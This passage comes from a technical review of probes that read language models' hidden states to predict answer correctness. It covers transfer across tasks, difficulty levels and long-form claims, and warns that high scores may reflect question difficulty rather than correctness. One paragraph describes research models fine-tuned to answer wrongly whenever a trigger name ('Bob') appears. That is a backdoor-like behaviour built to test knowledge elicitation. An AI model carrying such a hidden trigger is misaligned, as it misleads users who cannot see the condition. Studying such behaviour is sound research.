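Some of the disagreement comes from how researchers built their probes. Stacey and colleagues varied one design choice at a time and tested the resulting probes on SciQ, TriviaQA and PubMedQA. The table gives average PRR over six models with 3 to 9 billion parameters.

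| Layer and tokens | In distribution | Leave-one-out | Several datasets, different task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Middle layer, average over the response | 0.59 | 0.27 | 0.20 |
| Middle layer, last response token | 0.57 | 0.27 | 0.08 |
| Final layer, average over the response | 0.55 | 0.21 | 0.05 |
| 12 layers before the middle, average over the response | 0.42 | 0.06 | 0.08 |

On held-out questions from the training dataset, the first three designs differ by at most 0.04, so that comparison alone gives little reason to prefer the first. After a change of task, the first keeps a third of its score, while the other two keep less than a sixth. Yet many papers use the final layer or the last token.

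The last token may do badly because what it encodes depends on how a response ends, and summaries end differently from short answers. For Llama and Gemma, a token picked at random from the response had a PRR of 0.20 after a change of task, compared with 0.09 for the last token. Including the question in the average reduced PRR to 0.33 in distribution and 0.06 after a change of task.

The best layer differs between models. For Qwen 2.5 3B, a layer well past the middle scored 0.34 in the leave-one-out setting, while the middle layer scored 0.09.

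A probe on an early layer can even be nearly perfect on its training task and wrong on a close variant. In *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026) trained probes to tell true from false statements such as "The city of Paris is in France." In Llama 3.1 8B, probes on the fourth to tenth layers were nearly perfect on new statements of this form. On negated statements, such as the statement that Paris is not in Australia, their AUROC was close to 0, meaning they scored nearly every false statement above the true ones. Probes on middle layers handled both forms.

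How well a probe transfers also depends on the signal it is trained on. Stacey and colleagues trained the same network on attention patterns instead of hidden states. Averaged over Llama and Gemma, PRR was almost as high in distribution (0.54 compared with 0.58) and in the leave-one-out setting (0.28 compared with 0.29). After a change of task, it was 0.13, about half the 0.25 with hidden states. Probes trained on token probabilities did worse, even though the untrained baseline also uses them and holds up well on short answers.

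The type of classifier mattered less. Small networks with two to five layers and two transformer-based probes had similar scores when they all read the middle layer. The scores of linear probes depended on how they were fitted. After a change of task, a linear probe fitted by gradient descent had a PRR of 0.26, close to SAPLMA's 0.25. One fitted with the exact least-squares solution had a PRR of 0.05, probably because it overfits the training data more.

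### Backing off to the baseline

With Llama, the probe is better on familiar short answers and the sequence probability is better on unfamiliar ones, so a grader could switch between them. Stacey and colleagues do this with a method they call hybrid back-off. For each new output, it works as follows:

1. Measure how far the output's hidden state h lies from the training data. The measure is the Mahalanobis distance, √((h − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (h − μ)), where μ is the mean of the training hidden states and Σ is their covariance matrix. A given difference counts for more in directions where the training data vary little.
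2. Rank this distance among those of the N training examples, with the closest first, and divide the rank by N + 1. The result, R, is near 0 for a typical example and near 1 for an unusual one.
3. Set the baseline's weight to R + 0.5 if R is at most 0.5, and to 1 otherwise. The probe gets the remaining weight.
4. Replace the probe's score and the baseline's score by their ranks within the test set, scaled to lie between 0 and 1, and take the weighted average.

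Suppose an output is farther from the training data than a quarter of the training examples, so R = 0.25. The baseline then gets a weight of 0.75 and the probe 0.25. If the probe ranks the output at 0.8 and the baseline ranks it at 0.4, the combined score is 0.25 × 0.8 + 0.75 × 0.4 = 0.5. If an output is farther away than half of the training examples, the probe gets no weight.

| Answers and method | In distribution | Leave-one-out | Three larger shifts |
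|---|---|---|---|
| Short, Llama: hybrid back-off | 0.66 | 0.61 | 0.57 |
| Short, Llama: sequence probability | 0.57 | 0.57 | 0.57 |
| Short, Gemma: hybrid back-off | 0.67 | 0.61 | 0.64 |
| Short, Gemma: sequence probability | 0.64 | 0.64 | 0.64 |
| Long, Llama: hybrid back-off | 0.20 | 0.02 | −0.01 to 0.03 |
| Long, Llama: middle-layer probe | 0.32 | 0.03 | 0.04 to 0.12 |

On short answers, the combination beats both the probe and the baseline in distribution. Under the three larger shifts, it scores the same as the baseline, so its only benefit there is avoiding a bad probe. A user who expects a large shift could get the same result without training a probe. In the leave-one-out setting, the combination gains 0.04 over the baseline for Llama and loses 0.03 for Gemma.

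The method relies heavily on the baseline even on familiar data. If new outputs are spread around μ in the same way as the training examples, the probe gets no weight on half of them, and its average weight is only one eighth. This suits short answers, but on long answers the baseline is no better than chance, so backing off to it discards what the probe learned. For Gemma's long answers, hybrid back-off scored 0.03 in distribution, compared with 0.32 for the probe alone. The method also can't score a single output as it arrives, because the rank in step 4 requires a whole set of outputs.

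To let the classifier learn the weights, Ha and Vo added four or five features based on token probabilities and entropy to the 4,096 numbers in the hidden state, then trained a random forest, a classifier made of many decision trees. This improved transfer in most cases but made it worse in some. In some of the failures, the forest gave the few probability features too little weight compared with the hidden-state features. This is predictable, because the forest learns its weights from the training dataset, where the hidden states are the better signal. Keeping only the 300 hidden-state features most correlated with correctness didn't consistently solve the problem.

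### From easy questions to hard ones

Changes in difficulty deserve separate treatment because gold answers are easiest to get for easy questions. If experts can check simple proofs but not difficult ones, a grader for difficult proofs has to learn from the simple ones.

Mallen, Brumley and colleagues (2023), in *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models*, ran an early test of this idea. They fine-tuned models with 410 million to 12 billion parameters to answer correctly when the name "Alice" appeared in the prompt and to make systematic errors when it was "Bob". In one of the 12 datasets, for example, Bob's sums were wrong in the first digit. The researchers then trained probes on the easiest quarter of Alice's questions and tested them on the hardest quarter of Bob's. Sums counted as harder when the numbers were larger, and questions about cities counted as harder when the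 populations were smaller.

They reported how much of the gap between a weak and a strong predictor each probe recovered:

share recovered = (AUROC − floor) / (ceiling − floor)

The best probe was a logistic regression that used the hidden states for both possible answers to each question. It reached an AUROC of 0.79, which recovered about 75% of the gap between the floor of 0.53 and the ceiling of 0.87. The floor came from a probe trained to predict Bob's wrong answers, and the ceiling from one trained on correct labels for Alice's hard questions. Moving from easy to hard questions without also switching from Alice to Bob reduced AUROC only slightly.

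When Mallen and colleagues fitted the contrast-consistent search of Burns and colleagues on only the easy questions, it recovered 54% of the gap. Adding the hard questions, without labels, reduced this to 15%.

Mallen and colleagues also proposed a way to choose a layer without testing on hard questions. They measure how far each layer's AUROC exceeds 0.5 on held-out questions like the training ones, then pick the earliest layer whose margin is at least 95% of the largest. In their experiments, probes on late layers sometimes tracked whatever the model was going to output, including Bob's errors, and the rule favors layers before this starts. The rule is consistent with ProbeDrift's finding that the final layer transfers badly, although no one has tested it on ProbeDrift.

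Poulis and colleagues reached a more pessimistic conclusion in 2026 when they made questions harder in a different way, by increasing the number of steps needed to check a statement. A probe trained on single facts about cities also worked on negations and on pairs of facts, but it failed on statements that require counting, such as a claim that exactly two of five listed cities are in Germany. A probe trained on counts over two cities did little better, with an AUROC of 0.57 on lists of five, compared with 0.82 for a probe trained on lists of five. The hidden states therefore contained information about whether the longer counts were right, but the probe trained on the easier task could not detect it.

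In arithmetic, a probe trained on one-step equations such as 37 + 15 = 52 lost much of its accuracy on two-step equations and more on three-step ones. A probe trained on two-step equations stayed below 0.65 on three-step ones. The signal for three-step equations may itself be weak, since with one of the prompts, even a probe trained on them scored only 0.59 on new ones. Longer statements were also harder in these datasets, so length could explain part of the loss.

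These results are compatible with those of Mallen and colleagues. Adding larger numbers or recalling a smaller city is harder but takes the same kind of step as the easier version. Counting over five cities requires the model to keep track of intermediate results within a single pass through its layers.

### Harder questions with written reasoning

Transfer looks better in *Reasoning Models Know When They're Right* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2025), possibly because a model that writes out its reasoning does not have to keep every intermediate result in one hidden state. Reasoning models often reach an answer, then write "wait" or "alternatively" and try another approach. Zhang and colleagues split the reasoning at such words, so that each piece ended with an intermediate answer. They had Gemini 2.0 Flash extract each answer and compare it with the gold answer, and used these labels to train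 a small classifier on the final layer's hidden state at the last token of each piece.

The table shows how the probes transferred for R1-Distill-Llama-8B, a Llama model fine-tuned on reasoning generated by the larger DeepSeek-R1. Each cell gives AUROC, then calibration error. AIME is a mathematics competition for strong high school students, and KnowLogic consists of multiple-choice logic puzzles.

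| Training data | GSM8K | MATH | AIME | KnowLogic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same as test data | 0.82, 0.05 | 0.84, 0.03 | 0.80, 0.10 | 0.67, 0.07 |
| GSM8K | – | 0.80, 0.08 | 0.69, 0.25 | 0.56, 0.10 |
| MATH | 0.83, 0.04 | – | 0.76, 0.28 | 0.63, 0.08 |
| KnowLogic | 0.77, 0.17 | 0.74, 0.19 | 0.81, 0.31 | – |

Probes trained on GSM8K and MATH transfer to each other with almost no loss, even though MATH is much harder. On AIME, the MATH probe still ranks answers nearly as well as a probe trained on AIME, but its calibration error is almost three times as large. The KnowLogic probe has the best AUROC on AIME and the worst calibration. So a user could rely on such a probe to choose which answers to check first, but not to estimate the chance that an answer is right. A likely cause of the poor calibration is that the share of correct answers differs between the datasets, which changes how likely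 an answer with a given score is to be right without necessarily changing how the answers rank.

On familiar data, Zhang and colleagues used a probe to stop a model's reasoning once an intermediate answer scored high enough, which cut the number of tokens by up to 24% without reducing accuracy. When they applied the same method to Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, which gives much shorter explanations, the probe ranked answers much less accurately.

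Probes that read only the question do worse on harder problems. *LLMs Encode Their Failures* (Lugoloobi, Foster and colleagues, 2026) uses a model's hidden states from before it begins to answer to predict whether the majority vote over five attempts will be correct. The table gives AUROC. "Own" means the probe was trained and tested on questions from the same dataset. OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b has three settings for how long it reasons.

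| Answering model | MATH: own | MATH: from GSM8K | GSM8K: own | GSM8K: from MATH |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 0.84 | 0.80 | 0.76 | 0.73 |
| Qwen2.5-Math 1.5B | 0.84 | 0.76 | 0.76 | 0.73 |
| Qwen2.5-Math 7B | 0.85 | 0.79 | 0.77 | 0.72 |
| R1-Distill-Qwen 7B | 0.74 | 0.59 | 0.64 | 0.52 |
| gpt-oss-20b, low | 0.85 | 0.66 | 0.76 | 0.71 |
| gpt-oss-20b, medium | 0.85 | 0.54 | 0.63 | 0.73 |
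| gpt-oss-20b, high | 0.86 | 0.66 | 0.69 | 0.69 |

For all seven models, the score drops more when the probe goes from easy to hard questions than from hard to easy, though for Qwen2.5-Math 7B the drops are nearly equal. When the probe is trained on GSM8K, the score drops by 0.05 to 0.08 for the three Qwen2.5 models, which write fairly short solutions, and by 0.15 to 0.31 for the reasoning models. A long chain of reasoning gives a model many chances to find or lose the right answer after the probe reads its state.

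Even the better transfers are modest. A classifier trained on MATH using only which words each question contains scored 0.76 to 0.78 for the Qwen2.5-Math and gpt-oss models. The probes trained on GSM8K roughly match it for Qwen2.5-Math and do worse for gpt-oss, although they were trained without any MATH labels.

Lugoloobi and colleagues also tested transfer to AIME, but the results are very unstable because there are only 30 questions. With its longest reasoning, gpt-oss-20b solved about 96% of them, leaving roughly one error, so AUROC depends on where the probe ranks that question. Across the seven settings, probes trained on GSM8K had AUROCs from 0.21 to 1.00 on AIME.

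A probe's input representation can also affect transfer from harder to easier questions. *Relative representations* describe a hidden state by its similarity to a fixed set of reference examples instead of its raw values. In *Relative Representations Enable Portable White-Box Monitoring Across Language Models* (2026), probes trained on MATH and tested on GSM8K after 128 generated tokens had an AUROC of 0.75 with relative representations and 0.63 with ordinary hidden states.

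Difficulty also limits transfer when researchers train a whole language model instead of a probe. *Revisiting Generalization Across Difficulty Levels* (2025) reports that training helps less as the gap between training and test difficulty grows, whether the training questions are easier or harder. On ARC, a set of school science questions, training at one level of difficulty barely improved results at the others. A few gold answers for hard questions may therefore help a grader more than many for easy ones.

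## Transfer from short answers to long open-ended text

Most transfer results so far concern answers of a few words or a single final result. The description of Tiztoutine contains about twenty claims, some true and some false, and no training labels for that kind of text are easy to obtain.

### Why a long text has no single grade

Suppose a description makes 20 claims and 17 are true. It is labeled wrong if every claim must be true, right if only most must be, and 0.85 if the grade is the share of true claims. Requiring every claim to be true also makes longer texts more likely to be labeled wrong. If each claim has a 95% chance of being true, independently of the others, a text with 20 claims is entirely true 36% of the time, and a text with 40 claims 13% of the time. A probe trained on such labels could therefore do well by measuring length.

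The usual remedy is to grade each claim separately:

1. A language model splits the text into atomic claims, short statements that each contain one piece of information.
2. The grader takes the answering model's hidden states, or features computed from its internal signals, for the words behind each claim.
3. A probe turns these into a score for the claim.
4. If the whole text needs a grade, the grader combines the scores.

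FActScore, a method from 2023, made the splitting step standard, but it checks each claim against Wikipedia instead of using a probe.

### One biography, step by step

Srey and colleagues print part of a biography that Qwen3-8B wrote of the British actress Gemma Arterton. According to the biography, she gained international recognition as the Bond girl in *Quantum of Solace* (2008), which launched her Hollywood career, and also appeared in *The Golden Compass* (2007) and *Tinker Tailor Soldier Spy* (2011). She was in *Quantum of Solace* but not in the other two films.

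Splitting this passage into claims gives one for each film and one about her career, but loses how they fit together. The text lists a 2007 film in a Hollywood career that supposedly took off in 2008, and a grader that looks at each claim alone would miss this clue. *Long-Form Information Alignment Evaluation Beyond Atomic Facts* (Zheng, Lapata and Pan, 2025) tested an extreme case by reordering true events from plot summaries so that the new text implied false causes. FActScore's AUROC for distinguishing the honest summaries from the misleading ones was 0.50, which is chance level, while the same language model reached 0.64 when it judged the whole text at once. A claim-level probe uses hidden states that depend on the preceding text, but its labels still come from claims judged one at a time.

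*Towards Effective Extraction and Evaluation of Factual Claims* (2025) points out that it is also unclear where to stop splitting claims. The claim that Arterton appeared in *The Golden Compass*, for example, contains the true claim that the film exists. Other claims lose their point when split. *VERISCORE* (2024) found that claims in a sample of explanatory answers averaged 12 words, versus 7 in biographies, and that checking the shorter statements inside a long claim doesn't establish that the whole claim is true.

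Each claim also has to make sense alone, so "she" becomes "Gemma Arterton". If the splitter writes "the British actress Gemma Arterton" instead, the claim gains a second fact, and an error in either fact can cause the other to be marked wrong. In *Molecular Facts* (2024), one rewriting method added unnecessary facts to at least 1.7% of claims, and another to at least 9.6%.

The answering model never wrote the reworded claim, so the original run has no hidden states for it. Srey and colleagues therefore have the splitter copy the shortest passage each claim came from, and they take their features from those tokens. In this example, the passage is little more than a film's title and year. Hidden states can't reflect later text, so the features for the title would be the same even if the next sentence said that her scenes had been cut.

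Each score below is the estimated probability that a claim is true. The biography probe was trained on 256 labeled claims from other biographies, and the benchmark probes only on short answers.

| Film | Biography probe | One benchmark probe | Average of three benchmark probes |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Quantum of Solace* (true) | 0.01 | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| *The Golden Compass* (false) | 0.01 | 0.06 | 0.36 |
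| *Tinker Tailor Soldier Spy* (false) | 0.95 | 0.22 | 0.33 |

With a cut-off of 0.5, the benchmark probes get all three films right and the biography probe gets one right. Srey and colleagues chose this passage as an illustration, and the difference between the probes is much smaller over hundreds of claims.

Averaging the middle column gives 0.34, close to the actual share of true claims, which is one third. Multiplying gives 0.01, the chance that all three claims are true if errors are independent. Errors often aren't independent, since a model that confuses two actresses will get several films wrong. The average, however, treats all claims as equally important. Adding ten safe claims scored at 0.95, such as that Arterton is an actress, would raise it from 0.34 to 0.81 even though both false films would still be in the text.

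No step can detect an omission. If the biography left out the Bond film, there would be no tokens about it to take hidden states from, so the omission would not lower the grade. A biography cut to one sentence that is almost certainly true would get the highest grade.

Measuring omissions requires a list of what the text should contain. Jafari, Allan and Iyyer (2026), in *Beyond Precision*, build this list from retrieved documents and have a language model rate each fact's importance. Their score is the total importance of the facts covered, divided by the total importance of all the listed facts. If three facts have importance 1, 0.5 and 0.25 and a text covers only the last, it scores 0.25/1.75 = 0.14, compared with 0.33 if all facts count equally.

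With equal weights, six models covered 3 to 11% of the listed facts in biographies. These figures are rough, because the retrieved evidence supported only 6 to 14% of the models' claims, which suggests that the documents were probably a poor match for the texts. A grader that needs a list of facts is also no longer reference-free.

### Nineteen kinds of features

Before turning to long texts, Srey and colleagues compared 19 kinds of features on seven benchmarks. Three have short factual answers, two have yes-or-no questions and two are multiple-choice. They used about 1,000 questions from each benchmark and tested five models with 4 to 12 billion parameters. By default, they used a linear probe.

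Some features are whole hidden states with thousands of numbers. Others compress the model's internal signals:

- The lookback ratio measures how much of its attention each attention head gives to the prompt and how much to the text written so far.
- The layer probabilities are the ten highest token probabilities at each layer, read with the logit lens.
- Internal variance consists of just three numbers. Two measure how much the hidden state changes across layers, and the third is the entropy of the output, or how evenly the model spreads its probability over possible next tokens.

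Circular variance, one of the three numbers in internal variance, is 1 minus the length of the average of the layers' hidden states, after each is scaled to length 1. It is 0 if all the hidden states point the same way. For two layers with hidden states at right angles, the average has length 0.71, so the circular variance is 0.29. Another of the three numbers, the covariance determinant, uses the same kind of formula as EigenScore but compares the layers of one answer instead of several answers.

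The table gives AUROC. The in-distribution figures are averages over the five models, while the others are for Qwen3-8B only, so small differences between the first two columns mean little. "Different task" means a different answer format, for example when a probe trained on multiple-choice questions grades short answers.

| Features | In distribution | New dataset, same task | Different task |
|---|---|---|---|
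| Hidden state, average over tokens and layers | 0.83 | 0.80 | 0.64 |
| Hidden state, last token and final layer | 0.82 | 0.79 | 0.60 |
| Lookback ratio | 0.82 | 0.82 | 0.55 |
| Layer probabilities | 0.76 | 0.68 | 0.55 |
| Internal variance | 0.76 | 0.76 | 0.75 |
| Covariance determinant alone | 0.53 | 0.72 | 0.66 |

Hidden states and attention perform best in distribution, but they lose most of their lead over chance when the task changes, while internal variance loses almost none. The internal variance probe has only three weights and a constant, so it can learn little that is specific to one dataset. Compactness alone doesn't ensure transfer, though, because the layer probabilities are also compact and transferred badly here. The ranking of the features also changed considerably with Gemma 3 12B.

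The covariance determinant's apparent improvement under shift is misleading. A probe on a single number mainly learns whether high values are good or bad, and Srey and colleagues found that this direction differed between training sets. Some transferred probes happened to learn the direction that suited the test data.

On familiar data, using more than 128 to 256 labeled answers improved Qwen3-8B's probes only modestly. Small neural networks improved results with some of the weak features but barely helped with the strong ones, and they generally transferred worse than linear probes.

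On multiple-choice questions, probes usually did worst when the prompt had the model write one sentence of reasoning before its answer. Longer reasoning recovered part of the loss, and on competition mathematics it improved both Gemma's answers and the probes' performance.

### From benchmarks to claims about 500 subjects

Srey and colleagues then pooled the seven benchmarks, trained probes on about 7,000 short answers, and applied them to long texts without further labels. Qwen3-8B, Gemma 3 12B and Llama 3.1 8B wrote about 500 people, artworks, books, cities, events, inventions, landmarks and movies. The texts cover nine domains, including two sets of biographies, and each domain has 542 to 983 claims per model.

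For comparison, the researchers trained probes with the same features on 256 claims from the first set of biographies. They also tested scores that need no training, including semantic entropy and EigenScore. Semantic entropy samples several continuations, groups them by meaning and measures how evenly they are spread over the groups. Both scores used five samples each, while the probes needed only the original text.

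The table gives the average AUROC over the other eight domains, with standard errors of about 0.01.

| Grader | Training labels | Qwen3 8B | Gemma 3 12B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Last hidden state | Benchmarks | 0.58 | 0.59 | 0.55 |
| Last hidden state | Biographies | 0.62 | 0.59 | 0.56 |
| Layer probabilities | Benchmarks | 0.69 | 0.61 | 0.61 |
| Layer probabilities | Biographies | 0.62 | 0.56 | 0.54 |
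| Internal variance | Benchmarks | 0.68 | 0.59 | 0.66 |
| Internal variance | Biographies | 0.64 | 0.58 | 0.66 |
| Average of three compact probes | Benchmarks | 0.67 | 0.61 | 0.66 |
| Token entropy | None | 0.68 | 0.61 | 0.66 |
| Semantic entropy | None | 0.67 | 0.63 | 0.63 |
| EigenScore | None | 0.58 | 0.55 | 0.61 |

Some of what the probes learned from short answers carries over to long text. Probes trained on compact features from benchmarks match or beat probes trained on the same features from biographies, except for the lookback ratio, which does worse in all three models. The benchmark-trained probes are also competitive with the sampling methods and use a fraction of the compute.

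But token entropy needs no training and does about as well as the best of them. For each model, the best benchmark-trained probe beats entropy by less than 0.01, even when one picks that probe after seeing the results. Entropy is also one of the three numbers in internal variance, so some of that probe's success may come from entropy. In ProbeDrift, sequence probability was no better than chance on whole long answers, so token probabilities may be useful here because each claim is scored separately.

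Scores differ widely between domains, which the averages don't show. On Qwen's claims, the benchmark-trained probe on layer probabilities scored 0.80 for movies but 0.62 for events, where the benchmark-trained probe on the last hidden state scored 0.51. With Gemma, the average of three compact probes scored 0.73 on inventions, while no benchmark-trained probe exceeded 0.56 on books. The book results are noisy, though, because about 95% of Gemma's claims about books were labeled correct, leaving only 29 errors. Gemma's lookback ratio scored between 0.44 and 0.50 in all eight domains. A feature that works in one domain could therefore be useless for grading in another.

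The biography labels were much more useful on biographies than in other domains. With 64, 128 and 256 labeled claims, a linear probe on Qwen's last hidden state scored 0.65, 0.72 and 0.78 on new claims from the same set, but 0.58, 0.61 and 0.62 in the other domains. The benchmark-trained probe on the same hidden state scored 0.55 on those biographies. So a few hundred labels from the kind of text to be graded can be more useful than thousands from elsewhere. This depends on the features and the model, because Llama's internal variance scored 0.77 on the biographies whether the training labels came from biographies or benchmarks.

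The comparison is somewhat unfair to the biography-trained probes because the judge had reference pages only for the first set of biographies, where it marked any claim the page didn't support as wrong. It labeled 33% of Qwen's claims correct in the first set and 67% in the second. The two sets covered different people, but they also used different standards for "correct", and a probe trained on the stricter labels may have learned to predict what a reference page leaves out.

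### Training on long text

Training on long text avoids part of this shift. Han, Band and colleagues (2025) trained linear probes on hidden states to give each claim in a long text one factuality score (*Simple Factuality Probes Detect Hallucinations in Long-Form Natural Language Generation*). Srey and colleagues describe these probes as effective at detecting errors and able to transfer to texts about other subjects. They modeled their first set of biographies on this design, which achieved the 0.78 for Qwen with 256 labels.

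A score for a whole claim doesn't show which word is wrong, and it can't be computed until the claim is complete. In *Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation*, Obeso, Arditi and colleagues (2025) score every token as the model writes it, using probes trained to detect fabricated entities such as names, dates and citations. Claude 4 Sonnet searched the web for each entity in the training texts and labeled it as supported or not. Entities it couldn't find enough information about counted as fabricated, so the probes may also react to obscure facts that are true.

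The probe reads a late layer. An entity's score is the highest score among its tokens, because in a phrase such as "born in 2002" only the last digits may be wrong. Obeso and colleagues trained on about 25,000 texts, mostly long answers to factual questions, with some trivia. They also tested fine-tuning a small set of added weights together with the probe. This improves detection but changes the answering model unless the weights are removed.

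The table gives AUROC. LongFact asks for detailed factual answers, and HealthBench contains medical questions. The probes were not trained on HealthBench or MATH.

| Test data | Llama 3.1 8B: linear probe | With added weights | Best untrained score | Llama 3.3 70B: linear probe | With added weights | Best untrained score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LongFact | 0.85 | 0.89 | 0.76 | 0.87 | 0.90 | 0.71 |
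| HealthBench | 0.86 | 0.90 | 0.67 | 0.87 | 0.91 | 0.65 |
| TriviaQA | 0.92 | 0.97 | 0.94 | 0.95 | 0.98 | 0.84 |
| MATH | 0.85 | 0.88 | 0.85 | 0.86 | 0.88 | 0.79 |

Performance did not drop on medical topics, probably because the training texts covered many subjects and the answer format and labeling method stayed the same. The TriviaQA figures are inflated because Obeso and colleagues kept only questions that the model answered correctly in all five attempts or in none.

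Linear probes did worse when the form of the answer changed. On long text, probes trained only on trivia scored about 0.10 lower than those trained on long text, however many trivia examples the researchers added. On trivia, the probes trained on long text trailed the trivia-trained ones by less than 0.05. If the probes trained on long text scored about 0.85 on long text, as in the table, the trivia-trained ones scored around 0.75, no better than perplexity at 0.76. This agrees with Srey and colleagues' finding that probes trained on short answers roughly match token entropy.

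Even the better probes make many mistakes. On LongFact, the linear probe for the 8-billion-parameter model catches 59% of fabricated entities at a threshold that also flags 10% of real ones. In a text with 100 entities, 20 of them fabricated, it would flag about 12 fabricated entities and 8 real ones.

The labels are also imperfect. A human annotator agreed with Claude on 84% of 50 entities. When the researchers inserted known errors into passages based on Wikipedia, Claude found 81% of them and wrongly flagged 16% of the unchanged entities.

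Errors that join real entities in a false relation, such as "Tiztoutine is a town in Niger", are harder to locate. Obeso and colleagues told Claude to check whether each entity was correct in its context, and it sometimes labeled a longer phrase when no single entity was wrong, but they still list such errors as a limitation.

### Reading the text with a different model

Srey and colleagues also ran the finished texts through another model and used probes trained on that model's features. For Qwen3-8B's texts, the average of three benchmark-trained probes had a mean score across eight domains of 0.67 with Qwen3-8B's own features, 0.69 with those of the smaller Qwen3-4B and 0.62 with Gemma's. For Gemma's texts, the mean was 0.61 with Gemma's own features and 0.63 with those of either Qwen model. The choice of feature could matter more than the choice of model, since the lookback ratio scored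 only 0.44 when Qwen's texts were run through Gemma.

Obeso and colleagues found similar results with five models and the version of their probe with added weights. Detecting fabrications in another model's text usually changed AUROC by only 0.02 to 0.04. Larger models made better detectors, and text from smaller models was easier to grade. A small model may lack the knowledge to recognize that an obscure claim by a larger model is true.

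These results suggest that the probes rely largely on the text and the reading model's knowledge, rather than on a signal of uncertainty found only inside the model that wrote the text.

### Essays, advice and dialogue

All of these studies grade factual claims or entities. Researchers have hardly tested whether probes trained on short answers can grade essays, advice or dialogue. In Srey and colleagues' experiment, every long text answers a request for information about a named subject. They warn against applying their conclusions to open dialogue or multi-turn conversations.

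HealthBench comes closer to real advice, but Obeso and colleagues removed the multi-turn conversations and scored only the entities in each reply. A reply could therefore score well for naming real drugs and giving accurate doses, even if it failed to tell a patient to go to the hospital. *Grounding Probes* included dialogue in its transfer tests. Its probes, trained to find statements that a source text doesn't support, reached an AUROC of 0.84 to 0.94 on question answering and did less well on dialogue and summaries.

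Claim-level grading starts by splitting a text into claims, which removes the argument that connects them. This is a problem for essays, because an essay can argue badly even if every sentence in it is true. Chi and colleagues avoided this by training their essay probes on grades for whole essays, but such grades are expensive, and a benchmark of short answers can't provide them.

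## Whether the score detects wrong answers or only hard questions

Most of a model's wrong answers are to questions it finds hard, so a grader can look accurate on a benchmark just by recognizing hard questions, even if it can't tell a right answer from a wrong answer to the same question.

### A score based only on difficulty

Suppose a model answers 100 questions ten times each. It gets nine answers right on each of 50 easy questions and one right on each of 50 hard ones. A grader gives 0.9 to every answer to an easy question and 0.1 to every answer to a hard one. As in the earlier example with one question of each kind, AUROC over all the answers together (pooled AUROC) is 0.90, but within-problem AUROC is 0.50. The problem doesn't show up in calibration either. The grader is perfectly calibrated, because 90% of the answers it scores at 0.9 are right, as are 10% of those it scores at 0.1.

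*It's the Problem, Not the Path* gives a formula for how the two measures are related:

pooled AUROC = λ × within-problem AUROC + (1 − λ) × between-problem AUROC

Here λ is the share of correct-incorrect pairs in which both answers belong to the same question. The example has 500 correct and 500 incorrect answers, which make 250,000 pairs. Each question contributes 9 × 1 = 9 same-question pairs, or 900 in total, so λ is 0.0036. Raising within-problem AUROC from 0.5 to 1, with all other pairs unchanged, would add only 0.002 to the pooled figure. If a study collects one answer per question, λ is zero and pooled AUROC includes no within-problem comparisons.

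Pooling answers across questions can also hide a grader's ability to tell correct from incorrect answers to the same question. Suppose a grader gives the correct and incorrect answers to one question 0.9 and 0.7, and those to another question 0.5 and 0.3. It ranks both pairs correctly, but pooled AUROC is only 0.75 because the second question's correct answer scores below the first question's incorrect answer. Medical statisticians face the same issue when a patient characteristic affects a test's results. *Bayesian nonparametric inference for the covariate-adjusted ROC curve* (2018) shows that pooling patients can make a test look better or worse than it is among patients who share that characteristic.

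### What such a score is good for

A score based on difficulty is useful for deciding which answers to check. Suppose 500 of 1,000 answers are wrong and a reviewer has time to check 500. Checking the answers that the grader in the example scored at 0.1 would catch 450 errors, while checking a random half would catch about 250. Lugoloobi and colleagues use probes that read only the question to send each question to the model most likely to succeed, which also requires just an estimate of difficulty.

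The same score is useless for choosing among answers to the same question. Real probes are usually somewhat better than this extreme case. Xi and colleagues' probe had a within-problem AUROC of about 0.65, and picking the answer it scored highest worked about as well as taking a majority vote. They therefore recommend it for measuring confidence but not for selecting answers.

The confound also appears in next-token probabilities. *Certainty Is Not Just Correctness* (Zhou, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) studied four measures of how concentrated these probabilities are, using five models on competition mathematics and graduate-level science questions. For every combination of model and measure, average certainty was better at ranking questions by how often the model got them right than at ranking answers to the same question by correctness. With gpt-oss-20b, the ranking of answers to the same question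 was close to chance.

Zhou and colleagues also found that certainty early in a response reflects the question's difficulty. Certainty also carries weaker information about whether the answer is right, mostly near the end. They used certainty at the start to decide how many answers to sample, and certainty at the end to weight the votes. Compared with a majority vote over 256 samples, this cut the number of generated tokens by 82% and raised accuracy from 78.7% to 79.5%. The reduction in tokens came from the difficulty signal, and the small gain in accuracy came from weighting the votes, which helped some models more than others.

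### How much of a high AUROC is difficulty

*It's the Problem, Not the Path* tested how well difficulty alone predicts correctness by scoring 192,315 solutions from the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 without reading them. Each solution's score was the share of the model's other solutions to the same problem that were correct. The AUROC was 0.873, even though 92% of the problems had only one other solution. On GPQA, with 256 solutions per question from another model, the AUROC was 0.917. Papers that predict the outcome of reasoning from internal states report AUROCs of 0.79 to 0.95, so difficulty alone could produce many of those results.

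The paper then rebuilt a published probe that reads hidden states at the fourth token of the reasoning. Its AUROC pooled across problems was 0.849, about the same as in the original study. When it compared right and wrong solutions to the same problem, on 22 problems with enough of both, its AUROC was 0.496, and it stayed near chance at every position tested up to 512 tokens. A new probe, trained after subtracting each problem's average hidden state, reached 0.556 on this within-problem measure at 32 tokens. Most of the remaining signal came from three problems that the model rarely got wrong. In two of them, the wrong solutions were much shorter than the right ones because the model had answered without reasoning.

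These results concern the early part of a solution, and later positions can hold more information. When applied to the exact answer tokens, Orgad and colleagues' probe helped select the correct answer from 30 sampled answers to the same question, which a score based only on difficulty could not do.

Some evidence also suggests that a model's internal states carry a signal about correctness before it states an answer. In *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models*, Kirin (2026) studied a small model that runs the same layers four times for each token. A probe applied to the first 48 tokens of reasoning on logic questions, excluding responses that had already stated an answer, predicted correctness with a pooled AUROC of 0.758. On a second set of questions, token probabilities combined with simple facts about the question predicted correctness about as well as the probe did.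 But when Kirin compared a correct and an incorrect answer to the same question, the probe scored the correct one higher in 74% of 73 pairs, a small sample with a 95% interval of roughly 64 to 84%. A fine-tuned language model given the same tokens did about as well, so the visible text also contained much of the signal.

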